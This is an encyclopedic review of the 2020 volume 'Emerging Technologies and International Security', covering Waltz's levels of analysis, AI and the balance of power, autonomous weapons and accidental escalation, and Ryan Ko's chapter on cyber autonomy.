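# "Emerging Technologies and International Security: Machines, the State, and War" (Steff, Burton and Soare, 2020)

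## The book and its three levels of analysis

*Emerging Technologies and International Security* (2020) is an academic book on how new technologies affect war, the power of states and the relations between states and their citizens. Its editors, Reuben Steff, Joe Burton and Simona R. Soare, use "emerging technologies" to mean technologies that are still developing or spreading and whose effects on security are not yet settled. The book's examples include artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, drones, 3D printing, blockchain and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates real people). Fifteen other scholars wrote for the volume. Routledge published the hardback on 26 November 2020, with a copyright date of 2021, and the paperback in May 2022.

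The book has an introduction, fifteen numbered chapters and a conclusion. Burton's historical chapter comes first, before the three parts. The first part has four chapters on the international system, the second has four on the state, and the third has six on the state, society and non-state actors (such as companies, armed groups and individual hackers).

When the book was published, Steff and Burton were senior lecturers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and Burton also held a European research fellowship at the Université libre de Bruxelles. Soare was a senior associate analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, where she worked on transatlantic defence. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Steff has since become an assistant professor at Mendel University in Brno, in the Czech Republic.

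According to Routledge's description of the book, the editors' premise is that AI, robotics and automation could change international relations for the better, but also threaten peace and raise new ethical, legal and political questions about the role of humans in war. The editors hoped to offer findings at each level of analysis and a better understanding of how the international and the local connect. Steff gave much the same account in a late 2020 interview, Line of Defence's *Academic Spotlight*, and added New Zealand as an example of the smaller states the contributors examine to see how they adjust. Both accounts end with the spread of power from the state to society, individuals and non-state actors.

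### Waltz's three images

The book's framework and subtitle, *Machines, the State, and War*, are based on Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959), one of the founding works of international relations theory. Waltz examined where political philosophers located the major causes of war and grouped their answers under three headings, which he called images.

The first image locates the causes of war in human selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. On this view, peace requires better or wiser people. The second image locates the causes inside states. Woodrow Wilson and the English liberal Richard Cobden believed that despotic governments make wars and that self-governing peoples tend to avoid them. The third image, which Waltz drew largely from Rousseau, locates the causes in the system of states. States exist in anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above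 them to restrain them or settle their quarrels. Even a state that wants peace may attack because it fears what a growing neighbour will be able to do in ten years.

The sorting matters because each diagnosis implies a different remedy. Waltz compared a reformer who picks the wrong image to a surgeon who performs a skilful appendectomy on a patient with infected tonsils. But the images also depend on one another, which Waltz explained by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A bank robber's desire for money and his boldness are immediate, or efficient, causes of the robbery. Weak law enforcement is a permissive cause, which doesn't make him rob the bank but allows more robberies to happen. Similarly, the acts of people and governments are the efficient causes of any particular war, while anarchy is the permissive cause because nothing in it prevents wars.

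Realism, Waltz's school, is the theory that states with no authority above them compete for power to survive. Realists disagree about the source of this competition. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, traced it to a human desire for power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz contrasted this view with his own, that the structure of the international system is enough to explain the competition. The book's first part also refers repeatedly to the balance of power and polarity. The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Waltz held that states tend to balance against a strong rival whatever their intentions, because they all lack a higher authority. Polarity is the number of dominant powers, which is two in a bipolar system and several in a multipolar one.

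Waltz also wrote about technology, and he was sceptical that it would bring peace. He observed that every major advance in weapons has led someone to predict the end of war, as Alfred Nobel hoped of dynamite and Benjamin Franklin of the balloon. Waltz granted that more horrible weapons probably strengthen the desire for peace. But rapid advances also make it impossible to estimate an opponent's forces accurately, and a state that gains a brief lead may be tempted to use it while it lasts. On this account, a weapon's effect on peace depends heavily on the anarchy of the international system.

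### Society in place of the individual

Scholars of war commonly keep Waltz's three levels of analysis. Lopez and Johnson, in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, list them as international, domestic and individual. Steff, Burton and Soare keep the international system and the state, but replace the individual with the relation between state and society. Their subtitle instead replaces the "Man" in Waltz's title with "Machines".

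Replacing Waltz's individual level with the relation between a state and its society reverses the direction of the inquiry. Waltz's individual level explained war by human nature, which philosophers took to be much the same everywhere. The relation between a state and its society varies by country and changes over time, and the editors are interested mainly in how technology affects it. Waltz started from war and looked for its causes, whereas the editors start from technologies and look for their effects. Some of these effects are far removed from war, which is why the book can include a chapter on water supply in marginalised communities.

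Waltz traced the immediate causes of wars partly to the reason and passion of the few people who make policy. The editors replaced his level about human nature with one about society, which has no obvious place for the minister or commander who must decide whether to trust a machine's advice, although the role of humans in war is one of the book's declared concerns. The related question of how long machines will remain tools before they become collaborators also belongs to the replaced level. *Still 'The Human Thing'?*, an essay on technology and human agency, connects that question with Waltz's account of human nature.

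According to Albasar (2023), who reviewed the book in *Social Review of Technology and Change*, the editors also used levels to show technology eroding the boundaries between them. It does this partly by diffusing power, which puts capabilities once confined to governments into private hands. Dual use is another mechanism, because a technology with both military and civilian applications changes how states fight and how they deal with their own citizens. Burton gives the example of nuclear weapons, which produced a new atomic diplomacy between states. They also contributed to an increasingly centralised "national security state", changed culture and the media, and made governments treat their relations with citizens as a matter of security.

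The book's arrangement supports the editors' view. Albasar notes that the chapter on autonomous weapons, in the part on the international system, reads well alongside the chapter on American drones, in the part on the state. The same is true of the chapters on Russian information warfare and on deepfakes, which are also in different parts.

In the preface to the 2001 edition of *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz explained that he had first written of "levels" and changed the word to "image" at his wife's suggestion, because people who think in levels easily come to believe that they should choose whichever one seems to fit the subject. *Emerging Technologies and International Security* runs that risk when it assigns great-power AI competition to the system level and deepfakes to the society level, since one state can also use deepfakes against another.

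Waltz had already devoted his concluding chapter to how the levels interact. The editors' more distinctive claim is that technology moves power from one level to another. If they are right, analysts who watch only governments will miss important actors. The third image could still keep its force, because a world in which private groups own armed drones still has no authority above its states. Waltz maintained in 2001 that the great events of recent decades had left anarchy intact.

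### Determinism, social construction and Burton's cases

A framework of levels helps an analyst decide where to look for the effects of technology, but it does not settle whether technology itself drives change. Burton (2020) addresses that question in *Histories of technologies*, beginning with the different answers scholars have given. Realists regard military technology as a value-free tool that states develop to survive. Liberals see technology as a force for progress that spreads democratic norms and ties economies together. Marxist historians emphasise who owns the machines and how technology served colonial expansion. Critical security scholars treat facial recognition and fingerprinting as instruments of social control, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

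Burton thinks the deepest division, between technological determinism and the view that technologies are socially constructed, cuts across these schools. Determinists hold that technology independently shapes politics and society. Their opponents, in science and technology studies, hold that particular social and political settings determine which technologies people build and how they use them. Critics of determinism sometimes overlook its appeal. Chandler (1995) describes it as a theory with a single cause, a "billiard ball model of change", which would have great power to explain and predict if anyone could justify it. Most specialists think nobody has. IEEE Technology and Society, a publication of the engineers' association IEEE, contrasts the scholarly consensus on social shaping with the way prominent Americans talk about AI, as a force fundamentally out of control.

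Albasar places the book between the two views and credits Burton's chapter with staking out that ground. Burton works towards it through cases.

Mass surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the book's example of social construction. The American-led War on Terror coincided with the growth of the global internet, and the result was surveillance on a huge scale. On this view, politics determined how the United States used the technology, "and not vice versa". But the technology also mattered, because without the internet the agencies would have had far less to collect. In Waltz's terms, the internet looks like a permissive cause of the surveillance and the War on Terror like an efficient one.

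During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings across the Middle East that began in late 2010, social media let dissent surface, carried images of state brutality and helped activists to organise. Burton argues that a determinist reading, which these effects seem to support, leaves out economic inequality and the nature of the regimes, and that the same technologies also helped rulers to crush dissent.

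Burton treats the end of the Cold War similarly. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defence, put pressure on the Soviet Union to compete in technology, while television showed people in the east how the west lived. But the Soviet system also had deep structural weaknesses, and many people in the eastern bloc continued to identify with their nations rather than with communism or class. Burton concludes that technology played a part in both turning points but was "certainly not the formative factor". This nearly rejects technological determinism, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter's opening page. There he comes close to determinism, writing that technology "defined" the end of the Cold War and that awareness of western living standards, spread by communications technology, precipitated it.

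### Were the revolutions sudden?

Burton then examines the technologies themselves instead of the upheavals they were part of. Military writers use the term "revolutions in military affairs" for abrupt changes, often technological, that transform how wars are fought. Bousquet recounts how the historian Michael Roberts argued in the 1950s that portable firearms had radically altered tactics and strategy in the sixteenth century, and had thereby helped to bring about the modern state.

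Burton lists the usual candidates for a revolution in military affairs (RMA), from the crossbow and gunpowder to aircraft carriers, precision-guided munitions and cyber weapons, and doubts that they were as revolutionary as the term implies. Many drew on scientific knowledge that had built up over a long time. Historians don't agree on a list either. The Commonwealth Institute's *The RMA Debate* gives the example of blitzkrieg, which many consider the most notable recent case and which seems to have come from both technical and organisational innovation.

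Burton uses AI as an example of uneven progress. Since the 1950s, periods of intense interest have ended in "AI winters", when work stalled for lack of computing power and data. He wrote that whatever AI achieved in the 2020s would be the culmination of nearly a century of leaps and small steps. High-capacity lasers have a similar record. The American military has pursued them since the 1970s, and has dropped and revived them dozens of times as budgets tightened or progress in related fields raised new hopes.

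These histories are useful evidence against claims of overnight change, but they prove less than Burton seems to want. A technology can mature slowly and still have sudden effects once it works, so we can infer little from AI's seventy years of development about how quickly armies will have to adapt to it.

Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to judge whether a technology is revolutionary. Burton notes that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist most associated with the atomic bomb, did not create it alone, and that it came out of an intensified scientific effort with its own historical context. He also recalls that conventional incendiary bombing had killed 100,000 people in Tokyo before Hiroshima. Judged by destructive power, then, the first atomic bombs look less like a sharp break with earlier weapons. But Burton's own account of atomic diplomacy and the national security state gives strong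 grounds for calling them revolutionary if the test is how far a technology changes the behaviour of societies, states and the international system.

Even by the behavioural measure, though, whether there was a nuclear revolution depends on which behaviour one examines. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* separates strategy, the use of force in war, from grand strategy, a state's wider pursuit of security. It concludes that nuclear weapons were perhaps less revolutionary than the early nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie and others believed, but still inspired a special restraint in leaders on the brink of war.

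### Can the middle position be wrong?

Burton concludes that technology is only ever likely to be one variable among many in the great historical turning points, and a hard one to weigh or quantify. This is difficult to disagree with, which is its weakness as theory. It fits any case, whether technology matters a great deal or very little, whereas determinism could at least be refuted.

Albasar quotes a bolder slogan from the chapter, "technology is what states make of it", which adapts the constructivist Alexander Wendt's phrase "anarchy is what states make of it". Taken literally, the slogan is a claim of social construction rather than a middle position. It also implies that states have a control over technology that fits poorly with the book's claim that they are losing power.

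*War and Technology* (2009), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, takes a narrower middle position that can be tested. It argues that technology shapes warfare, the conduct of fighting, more than any other outside force does, but does not shape war itself, which is as old as states. Technology "opens doors" without forcing anyone through them. If social media opened a door in the Arab Spring, there should be countries with similar access and similar grievances where no uprising came, and comparing them with Egypt or Tunisia should show what else was needed.

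The surveillance case can also be tested by comparing states. If politics determined how governments used the internet, states with the same networks but no War on Terror should have built much less surveillance, or built it for other purposes. If they all ended up with similar systems, the determinists would have the stronger argument. Burton's cases cannot settle this, because each is a single episode in which both the technology and the upheaval were present. Soare's chapter on democratic and authoritarian regimes, in the book's second part, comes closer to the comparison needed, which is between different kinds of state with the same technology.

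## AI and the balance of power between states

The first part of *Emerging Technologies and International Security* examines which states will gain power from AI and which will lose it. According to Albasar, these chapters treat AI as a broad enabling technology and predict that it will narrow the technological gaps between the major powers. An enabling technology, such as electricity, improves many other tools and is not itself a weapon.

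### AI as an enabling technology

Michael Horowitz (2018) stated this view earlier and more fully in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile, a submarine or a tank. AI can steer a vehicle, interpret information or help commanders run a battle. Civilians and soldiers often need the same thing from it. For example, software that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as the software in Project Maven, an American military programme for analysing drone video.

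AI makes military strength harder to measure. Burton's chapter in *Emerging Technologies and International Security* describes realists as counting a nation's tanks, drones and aircraft carriers and assessing its ability to maintain and deploy them. AI hardly shows up in such a count. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted armed drone. A version flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside because only the software would differ.

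"Emerging Technologies and International Security" also suggests that AI will spread quickly. Nineteenth-century railways let armies move and mass troops faster, but demand for fast freight helped to build dense networks around the world, so no country could keep a lasting advantage in them. Stealth technology, by contrast, has only military uses and is expensive and complex, so few countries can copy it. If AI is more like the railway, a first-mover advantage (the lead a state gains by developing or fielding a technology first) should not last long.

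Waltz thought that states copy one another's military technology quickly. Horowitz noted that later research complicated this view. In his own theory, the speed depends on how much money and reorganisation an innovation requires. Reorganising can be hardest for the leading military power. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for launching planes that spotted targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield. Horowitz feared that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI, and pointed to its failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously.

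### Washington's fear of falling behind

James Johnson wrote the book's second chapter, on China's challenge to American leadership in innovation. Steff and Khusrow Abbasi wrote the fourth, on AI and the military balance between the two countries. Albasar summarises the two chapters together as reporting that the American defence community expects AI to transform the distribution of power, and that people in Washington worry about trailing China and want to protect their country's first-mover advantage.

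Johnson published a separate article on AI and polarity in 2019. According to its abstract, Johnson asks why the United States sees Chinese progress in dual-use AI as a threat to its first-mover advantage, and whether the rivalry will produce a bipolar or multipolar world.

China's 2017 national strategy, which Horowitz cites, also aimed to build a first-mover advantage in AI. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both governments still regard AI as a key factor in the future military balance.

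The book's chapters object to a popular comparison between the AI rivalry among states and the Cold War space race, which had only two contestants. According to Albasar, the chapters describe competition in AI as multipolar, because advances will narrow the gaps among the great powers and between them and technologically advanced small and medium powers. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, still likens the contest between China and the United States to the space race, as well as to the nuclear arms race.

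Horowitz suggests that AI could benefit middle powers. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, often struggle to recruit soldiers, and AI lets them spend money on machines instead. Swarms of cheap networked drones could also threaten the expensive ships and aircraft that the leading militaries rely on.

AI would make the world multipolar only if it raised a few large countries, perhaps India or Japan, close to the level of the United States and China. Narrower gaps between states would not be enough by themselves. Singapore, for example, could match much American military technology and still be too small to be a dominant power. AI could therefore make many small states harder to attack without changing the number of dominant powers.

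### Steff's warning to small states

In the book's third chapter, by contrast, Steff warns small states against the illusion that AI will be cheap and readily accessible on the international market, according to Albasar. States that believe this may become too dependent on the major powers, which in the long run could foster a bipolar system.

Steff had sounded much more hopeful in a June 2018 interview, Asia Media Centre's *Winner of AI race will determine leader of 21st century*. He said that New Zealand had to import new technologies over vast distances in past industrial revolutions, but that AI would be available to buy almost immediately. He saw no reason why New Zealand could not become a world leader in AI applications, which would not need a massive industrial base. He noted that some of the most innovative American AI companies had only a few employees. His conditions included robust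 investment in research and an effort to attract talent from abroad.

The chapter reverses the earlier forecast about the market, but its warning would hold even if that forecast had been right. A country can buy a product easily and still become dependent on the seller if it builds its armed forces around the product and the seller can later withhold it. The 2018 interview covered acquiring the technology but hardly touched on what happens to the buyer afterwards.

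Steff's argument about bipolarity is also incomplete, because Waltz judged polarity by states' own capabilities, regardless of their allies or suppliers. Small states were never likely to become dominant powers, so their dependence does not change how many there are. Dependence would favour bipolarity if it also extended to the larger middle powers, which might otherwise have become independent centres of military AI.

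### What would have to be true

According to the diffusion argument, companies develop AI for profit, and it spreads to other countries through sales, imitation and free release. Those countries' armed forces then adapt it, so the leading states lose their edge and more states can compete. This can happen only if useful military AI resembles civilian AI, enough computing power is affordable, and armies are willing to reorganise around AI.

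According to the argument from dependence, the best AI requires chips, data centres and expertise that few countries have, so other countries buy or rent AI from those few. They then build their forces around one supplier's systems, which makes it hard to switch and gives the supplier influence over them. The argument holds only if the inputs stay scarce and the substitutes are poor. A bipolar outcome also requires two rival suppliers of roughly equal weight, since a single dominant one would produce something closer to a unipolar world.

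Horowitz had considered both outcomes possible in 2018. A trained algorithm can spread easily because it is software and needs far less computing power to run than to create. But if most countries' companies could not afford the hardware for training, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the innovators would keep their advantage for longer. The two arguments therefore concern different parts of the technology, since finished models can spread around the world even if few actors have the means to make them.

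### Open-weight models and computing power

Open-weight models are the best evidence for diffusion. Their developers publish the numerical values that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. Any government can now obtain a model far more capable than anything the United States had when the book came out, and can keep it whatever the developer later decides.

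*The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that an AI developer in the region asked what would happen if Western powers turned their models off. Models that already run on someone else's machines partly address this fear, because those powers cannot turn them off.

But anyone who downloads an AI model still needs computers to run it. Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, which performs one constrained task. Today's general-purpose models often work as agents, carrying out long tasks in large teams, and an army that wanted to run thousands of them at once would need a data centre.

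RSIS notes that computing power, chips and energy remain concentrated in the major powers, and that some may try to exploit others' reliance on them. A government cut off from chips could keep its downloaded model but be unable to run it on a military scale.

A government that uses a free model still relies on the model's developer. It can keep the version it has downloaded, but it needs the developer to publish the next one, and without updates the model soon falls behind competing models.

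### How small states have responded

An RSIS commentary describes small states that have tried to make themselves hard to do without. Switzerland and Finland host two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Singapore has over 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables, and attracts both American and Chinese technology companies. Its Digital and Intelligence Service, the newest branch of its armed forces, uses AI for surveillance, simulation and cyber defence. The commentary concludes that AI has given small states more room to act but has not put them on equal terms with larger ones.

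This is better than the outcome Steff feared, though it doesn't remove the dependence. Much of what makes Singapore important to the industry belongs to foreign companies, including Google and Amazon. Singapore's strategy also relies on dealing with both sides, and rules about who may use which chips could make that harder.

Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, argues that many countries and companies compete in civilian AI, while military AI, which needs a great deal of data, computing and integration, centres on the United States and China. In this account, technical standards, dependence on hardware and the need for systems to work with an ally's draw other states towards one of the two. Şahin's argument is similar to Steff's, but Şahin explains more clearly how the dependence arises.

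Simple weapons are an exception. O'Neill (2024), in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, considers the spread of lethal autonomous weapons inevitable, but separates homemade and commercially based systems from military off-the-shelf and "boutique" ones. These types differ greatly in sophistication and in what they require of users. The case for diffusion is most convincing for the cheaper systems. A small state or an armed group may be able to build a crude autonomous drone even if it cannot use AI to run a battle.

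New Zealand, the country Steff had in mind in 2018, looks more like a dependent state than a leader. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF, 2025) said in reply to an information request that it was trialling AI for research but not using it operationally. A year later, New Zealand joined an American project to speed up the use of AI in warfighting, according to *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (Otago Daily Times, 2026).

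New Zealand has stayed out of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, whose second pillar covers advanced military technology. But the public broadcaster RNZ (2026) reports that New Zealand has made arrangements with its Five Eyes intelligence partners to develop emerging military technology. *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS*, an article from the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs (NZIIA), finds that the drones, satellite surveillance and data systems in the government's defence plan closely mirror AUKUS priorities. According to the article, these would give New Zealand a stronger voice in monitoring the Pacific, but the country could become locked in.

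Steff's view has hardened. According to the announcement of his October 2026 lecture, NZIIA's *New Zealand's Strategic (in)Security* (2026), he would argue that the country has fewer strategic choices than it perceives and less and less time to make them. But New Zealand was a close partner of the United States long before it was interested in AI, so its case is not evidence that AI created the dependence. A better test would be a state with no such ties that bought its military AI from one power and then found it could not change sides.

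Researchers disagree about the remedy. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that governments increasingly see deep interdependence as a vulnerability and now aim for autonomy. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers cannot achieve full independence in AI and advises them to form partnerships in which each contributes what it does best. Liu's advice seems more practical, because few countries can build the largest data centres. If such coalitions succeeded, they might also do more to spread power among states than the spread of AI models has done so far.

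### Autonomous weapons and accidental war

In the book's fifth chapter, Aiden Warren and Alek Hillas examine accidental war and lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Albasar welcomes the chapter for looking beyond zero-sum competition, in which one state's gain is another's loss. According to his summary, Warren and Hillas find existing arms control agreements inadequate for these weapons and call for more transparency and communication among state elites.

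In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) drew on the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled systems to conclude that autonomous weapons would spread easily and fuel an arms race. This would increase crisis instability (the pressure on each side to strike first) and the risk of escalation.

Speed is a large part of the problem. Suppose two rival fleets patrol the same waters with autonomous drones. One drone mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other side's drones return fire, and both fleets are fighting before either government knows what happened. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* warns that current rules may not deal with such escalation. American policy emphasises human judgement in the use of these systems, but commanders on both sides could deploy their drones carefully and still fail to foresee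 how the drones would react to each other.

Autonomous weapons could also make deliberate war more likely. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes war easier to accept at home, and recommends requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. It reports that China and Russia aim to start automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

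The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that these systems make unintended escalation more likely, though it also reports the opposing view that they are non-escalatory because they put fewer personnel at risk. An incident in June 2019 gives that opposing view some support. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But people made that decision and had hours to think about it, which they would not have if weapons retaliated by themselves.

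Autonomy is hard to limit through arms control partly because AI is an enabling technology. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not tell Horowitz's two versions of the Reaper apart by looking at them. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer adds that a binding duty to keep meaningful human control would need new diplomatic language, and that states are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy while arms control in general is in decline. Sauer still thinks regulation is imperative because the risks outweigh the military benefits.

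The transparency that Warren and Hillas propose avoids some of these difficulties, since governments can tell each other how their weapons will behave without first agreeing on a ban. They would have to do this before a crisis, because a telephone call between leaders is too slow to stop machines that have already begun to fire. The competition described in the book's other chapters also makes transparency harder, because a government that fears losing its first-mover advantage has a strong reason to keep its capabilities secret.

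Diplomats were slow to discuss the danger of accidents. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed in about 2016 that international discussion of the hazards had mainly been about who would be responsible for a machine's decisions. The discussion has since widened, and in 2025 the Australian National University sent the UN policy briefs on AI in decisions to use force, which cover unintended escalation and the possible benefits of AI in a nuclear crisis.

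The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. At the start of 2026 the members still had no binding rules on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

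## How technology changes states and societies

The chapters on the balance of power treat states mainly as rivals that want much the same things from technology. The contributors to the second part look inside the state. Albasar reports that they see the problems of emerging technologies as political and closely tied to the kind of regime that uses them.

### Democracies, authoritarian states and the same technologies

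Soare's chapter, "Politics in the Machine", opens the second part. According to its abstract, Soare argues that political context shapes how people develop and use emerging technologies, which in turn change how far, and by what means, governments can pursue their long-standing interests. An authoritarian government's fundamental interest is to stay in power at home, though, like democracies, it also wants technology for geopolitical reasons.

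According to Albasar's summary, authoritarian governments stay in power partly by controlling what their citizens read online. The West envisions AI that follows democratic principles, and its citizens can find information more freely. That freedom may give democracies an advantage in innovation, but it also lets disinformation circulate. Soare finds that authoritarian uses of the same online platforms can easily undermine the advantage.

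Governments with access to the same internet have used it differently, a kind of comparison that Burton's historical cases lacked. This supports the view that politics determines how a technology is used, but the support is limited because the United States built mass surveillance too.

The argument about innovation is also incomplete, because disinformation can damage elections and public trust without slowing down a country's laboratories. For democracies to lose their technological lead this way, something else would have to happen, such as a distrustful public beginning to reject new technologies. China's lead in open-weight models suggests that censorship at most hinders innovation. Its developers still trail the strongest American ones, but a shortage of advanced chips may explain that.

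Sean Ainsworth's chapter is about *informatsionnaya voyna* ("information war"). Albasar reports that Ainsworth follows two decades of Russian strategy and finds that disinformation campaigns, run with automated accounts and paid trolls, significantly affect power both within societies and internationally. Wilde and Sherman (2023) connect this with Soare's theme by suggesting that if Russian information warfare has any unified theory, its core tenet may be regime security. On this reading, censorship at home and disinformation abroad serve the same purpose, and Russia would be hard to deter from either because its rulers believe their survival depends on both.

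Francis Okpaleke and Burton examine the United States' use of armed drones under George W. Bush. According to Albasar, their chapter shows how drones undermined American policy and drew international criticism. Okpaleke's doctoral thesis, *The role of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (drones) in US grand strategy* (2021), explains that drones kill non-combatants as well as terrorists and cause anti-Americanism, so a tactical success can weaken American strategy in the long term. Okpaleke's later chapter, *Drone Warfare and US Grand Strategy During the Bush Administration* (2023), describes an American shift after 11 September 2001 from a defensive realist stance to an "offensive liberal" one, in which drones were used to kill the leaders of terrorist groups.

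It is hard to separate the effect of the drones from the effects of everything else the Bush administration did. The invasion of Iraq alone could account for much of the hostility. A stronger test of this argument would compare opinion in areas that drones struck with opinion in similar areas that they did not strike.

The second part also includes a chapter by Andrew Colarik and Richard Wilson on digital sovereignty and blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party needs to control.

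### Ko's case for cyber autonomy

Ryan Ko, a cyber security researcher at the University of Queensland, wrote *Cyber Autonomy* (2020), the most technical chapter in the book's third part. It begins with the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency. The finalists' systems found, proved and corrected software flaws in real time without human help, and as the contest went on they also attacked one another's machines. Ko thinks this showed that cyber autonomy was feasible. In cyber autonomy, software finds and repairs flaws at machine speed while people set the strategy. Ko distinguishes it from "hacking back", in which a defender deliberately attacks the source of an attack.

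Ko's main argument is about time. He uses five periods:

- X runs from the discovery of a flaw to its public announcement.
- Y is the time it takes to develop a patch, which is a correction to the software.
- Z is the time it takes to install the patch on the machines that need it.
- A is the time criminals need to turn a publicly announced flaw into a successful attack.
- B is the time they need to exploit a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

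Defenders lose when they take longer to repair a flaw than attackers take to exploit it. Publicly listing flaws helps both sides, because defenders learn what to repair and criminals learn where to look. Ko illustrates the danger with the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disabled unpatched equipment in British hospitals.

Ko reports that Z averaged 39 days in 2018 and that the slowest repair took 340 days. If, for illustration, X is 10 days, Y is 5 and A is 14, the defender needs 10 + 5 + 39 = 54 days and the attacker needs 14, so the defender loses by 40 days.

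This overstates the gap, because Ko defines A as beginning only when X has ended. The right comparison is between Y + Z, which is 44 days, and A, which is 14, so the machines are open to attack for 30 days. Most of the delay comes from installation, so even if an automated system could write the patch instantly and Y fell to zero, the machines would still be exposed for 25 days.

Ko explains that installation is slow because software in factories and emergency services has complex dependencies, and because nobody should abruptly shut down the software that runs a nuclear power plant. He therefore wants systems that repair themselves while they run, which the computer scientist Barton Miller compared to "fixing a car while we are driving it".

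With a zero-day, X can last indefinitely because criminals have no reason to announce what they have found. Automated discovery would help defenders much more here, since they cannot start fixing a flaw until someone on their side knows about it.

Ko also argues from scale that training more people cannot close the gap. He cites an average of 6,140 new Android apps a day in early 2018, which he says is about 8.5 a minute. The correct rate is about 4.3, and dividing by the minutes in half a day gives Ko's figure. He also cites over 350,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, or about four a second. The error does little to weaken his conclusion, although neither count measures how many serious flaws need repair.

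### From data to strategy

Ko proposes four phases of maturity on the way to full cyber autonomy. In phase 1, data fusion, tools collect records from many devices and show the risks to an administrator, often in traffic-light colours. Most of this information is historical. In phase 2, workflow automation, tools also respond to simple situations by following sets of prewritten rules, which the industry calls "playbooks". Ko placed the industry in phase 2 when he wrote, though some sectors, such as defence, hoped to reach phase 3.

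In phase 3, operational autonomy, tools take account of how the organisation they protect works, including its changing processes and policies. They look for flaws continuously, so the organisation needs fewer people to audit software by hand. In phase 4, strategic autonomy, users describe a strategy in plain language and the system carries it out within ethical expectations and the norms of different jurisdictions. Ko thought this would require artificial general intelligence. People with no technical background could then defend themselves and identify their attackers.

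The ability to take instructions in plain language has turned out to be a poor marker of the highest phase, because today's AI agents already have it, whether or not they reliably follow an organisation's policies. Ko's other conditions for phases 3 and 4, such as resistance to deliberately misleading data, are better tests.

The same tools can be used to attack as well as defend, and Ko fears a widening gap between those who have them and those who do not. At the extreme, a more powerful state or organisation would control every device that other people use, and through them their activities and civil liberties. Ko doubts that ethical restraint would last against adversaries who did not share it, especially after a few prominent attacks had pressed leaders to act quickly. As a modest first step, he proposes that research ethics committees, which mostly consider biological risks, examine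 cyber security and data science as carefully.

Assigning responsibility is also difficult. In the Mirai attack of 2016, criminals took over cameras, medical devices and other ordinary equipment and used them to make sites such as Twitter and Netflix inaccessible. Many of the owners did not know their devices were being used. Ko asks whether such owners are accountable, and who would be accountable if an undiscovered bug caused a fully autonomous defence system to bring down infrastructure. He does not answer either question.

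Ko expects the shortage of cyber security workers to become a shortage of excellent ones. His main example is penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. He writes in the abstract that automation made manual testing a "sunset industry overnight", then adds that testers still earn relatively high salaries. He is more careful in the body of the chapter, where he writes that firms which depend on manual testing face this future. If machines take over the routine work, beginners will also have fewer chances to gain the experience that employers want. Ko recommends training researchers and toolmakers, and teaching all programmers to write secure code.

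### Has automation replaced the penetration tester?

DARPA later held a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. It used real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, rather than software written for the contest, as in 2016. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. In Ko's terms, Y had shrunk from days to less than an hour for many flaws.

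Attackers gain from the same progress. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

Better exploitation shortens A and B. If A fell from 14 days to 2 in the earlier example and patches became instant, but installation still took 39 days, the machines would be exposed for 37 days instead of 30, so automation on both sides would have left the defender worse off. The head start Anthropic gave selected defenders therefore makes sense, but it helps only those who can install their patches before attackers obtain a similar model.

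A more lasting remedy is to remove flaws before criminals can exploit them. One way is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. Ko cautions that even software verified this way leaves some chance of "untested what-ifs".

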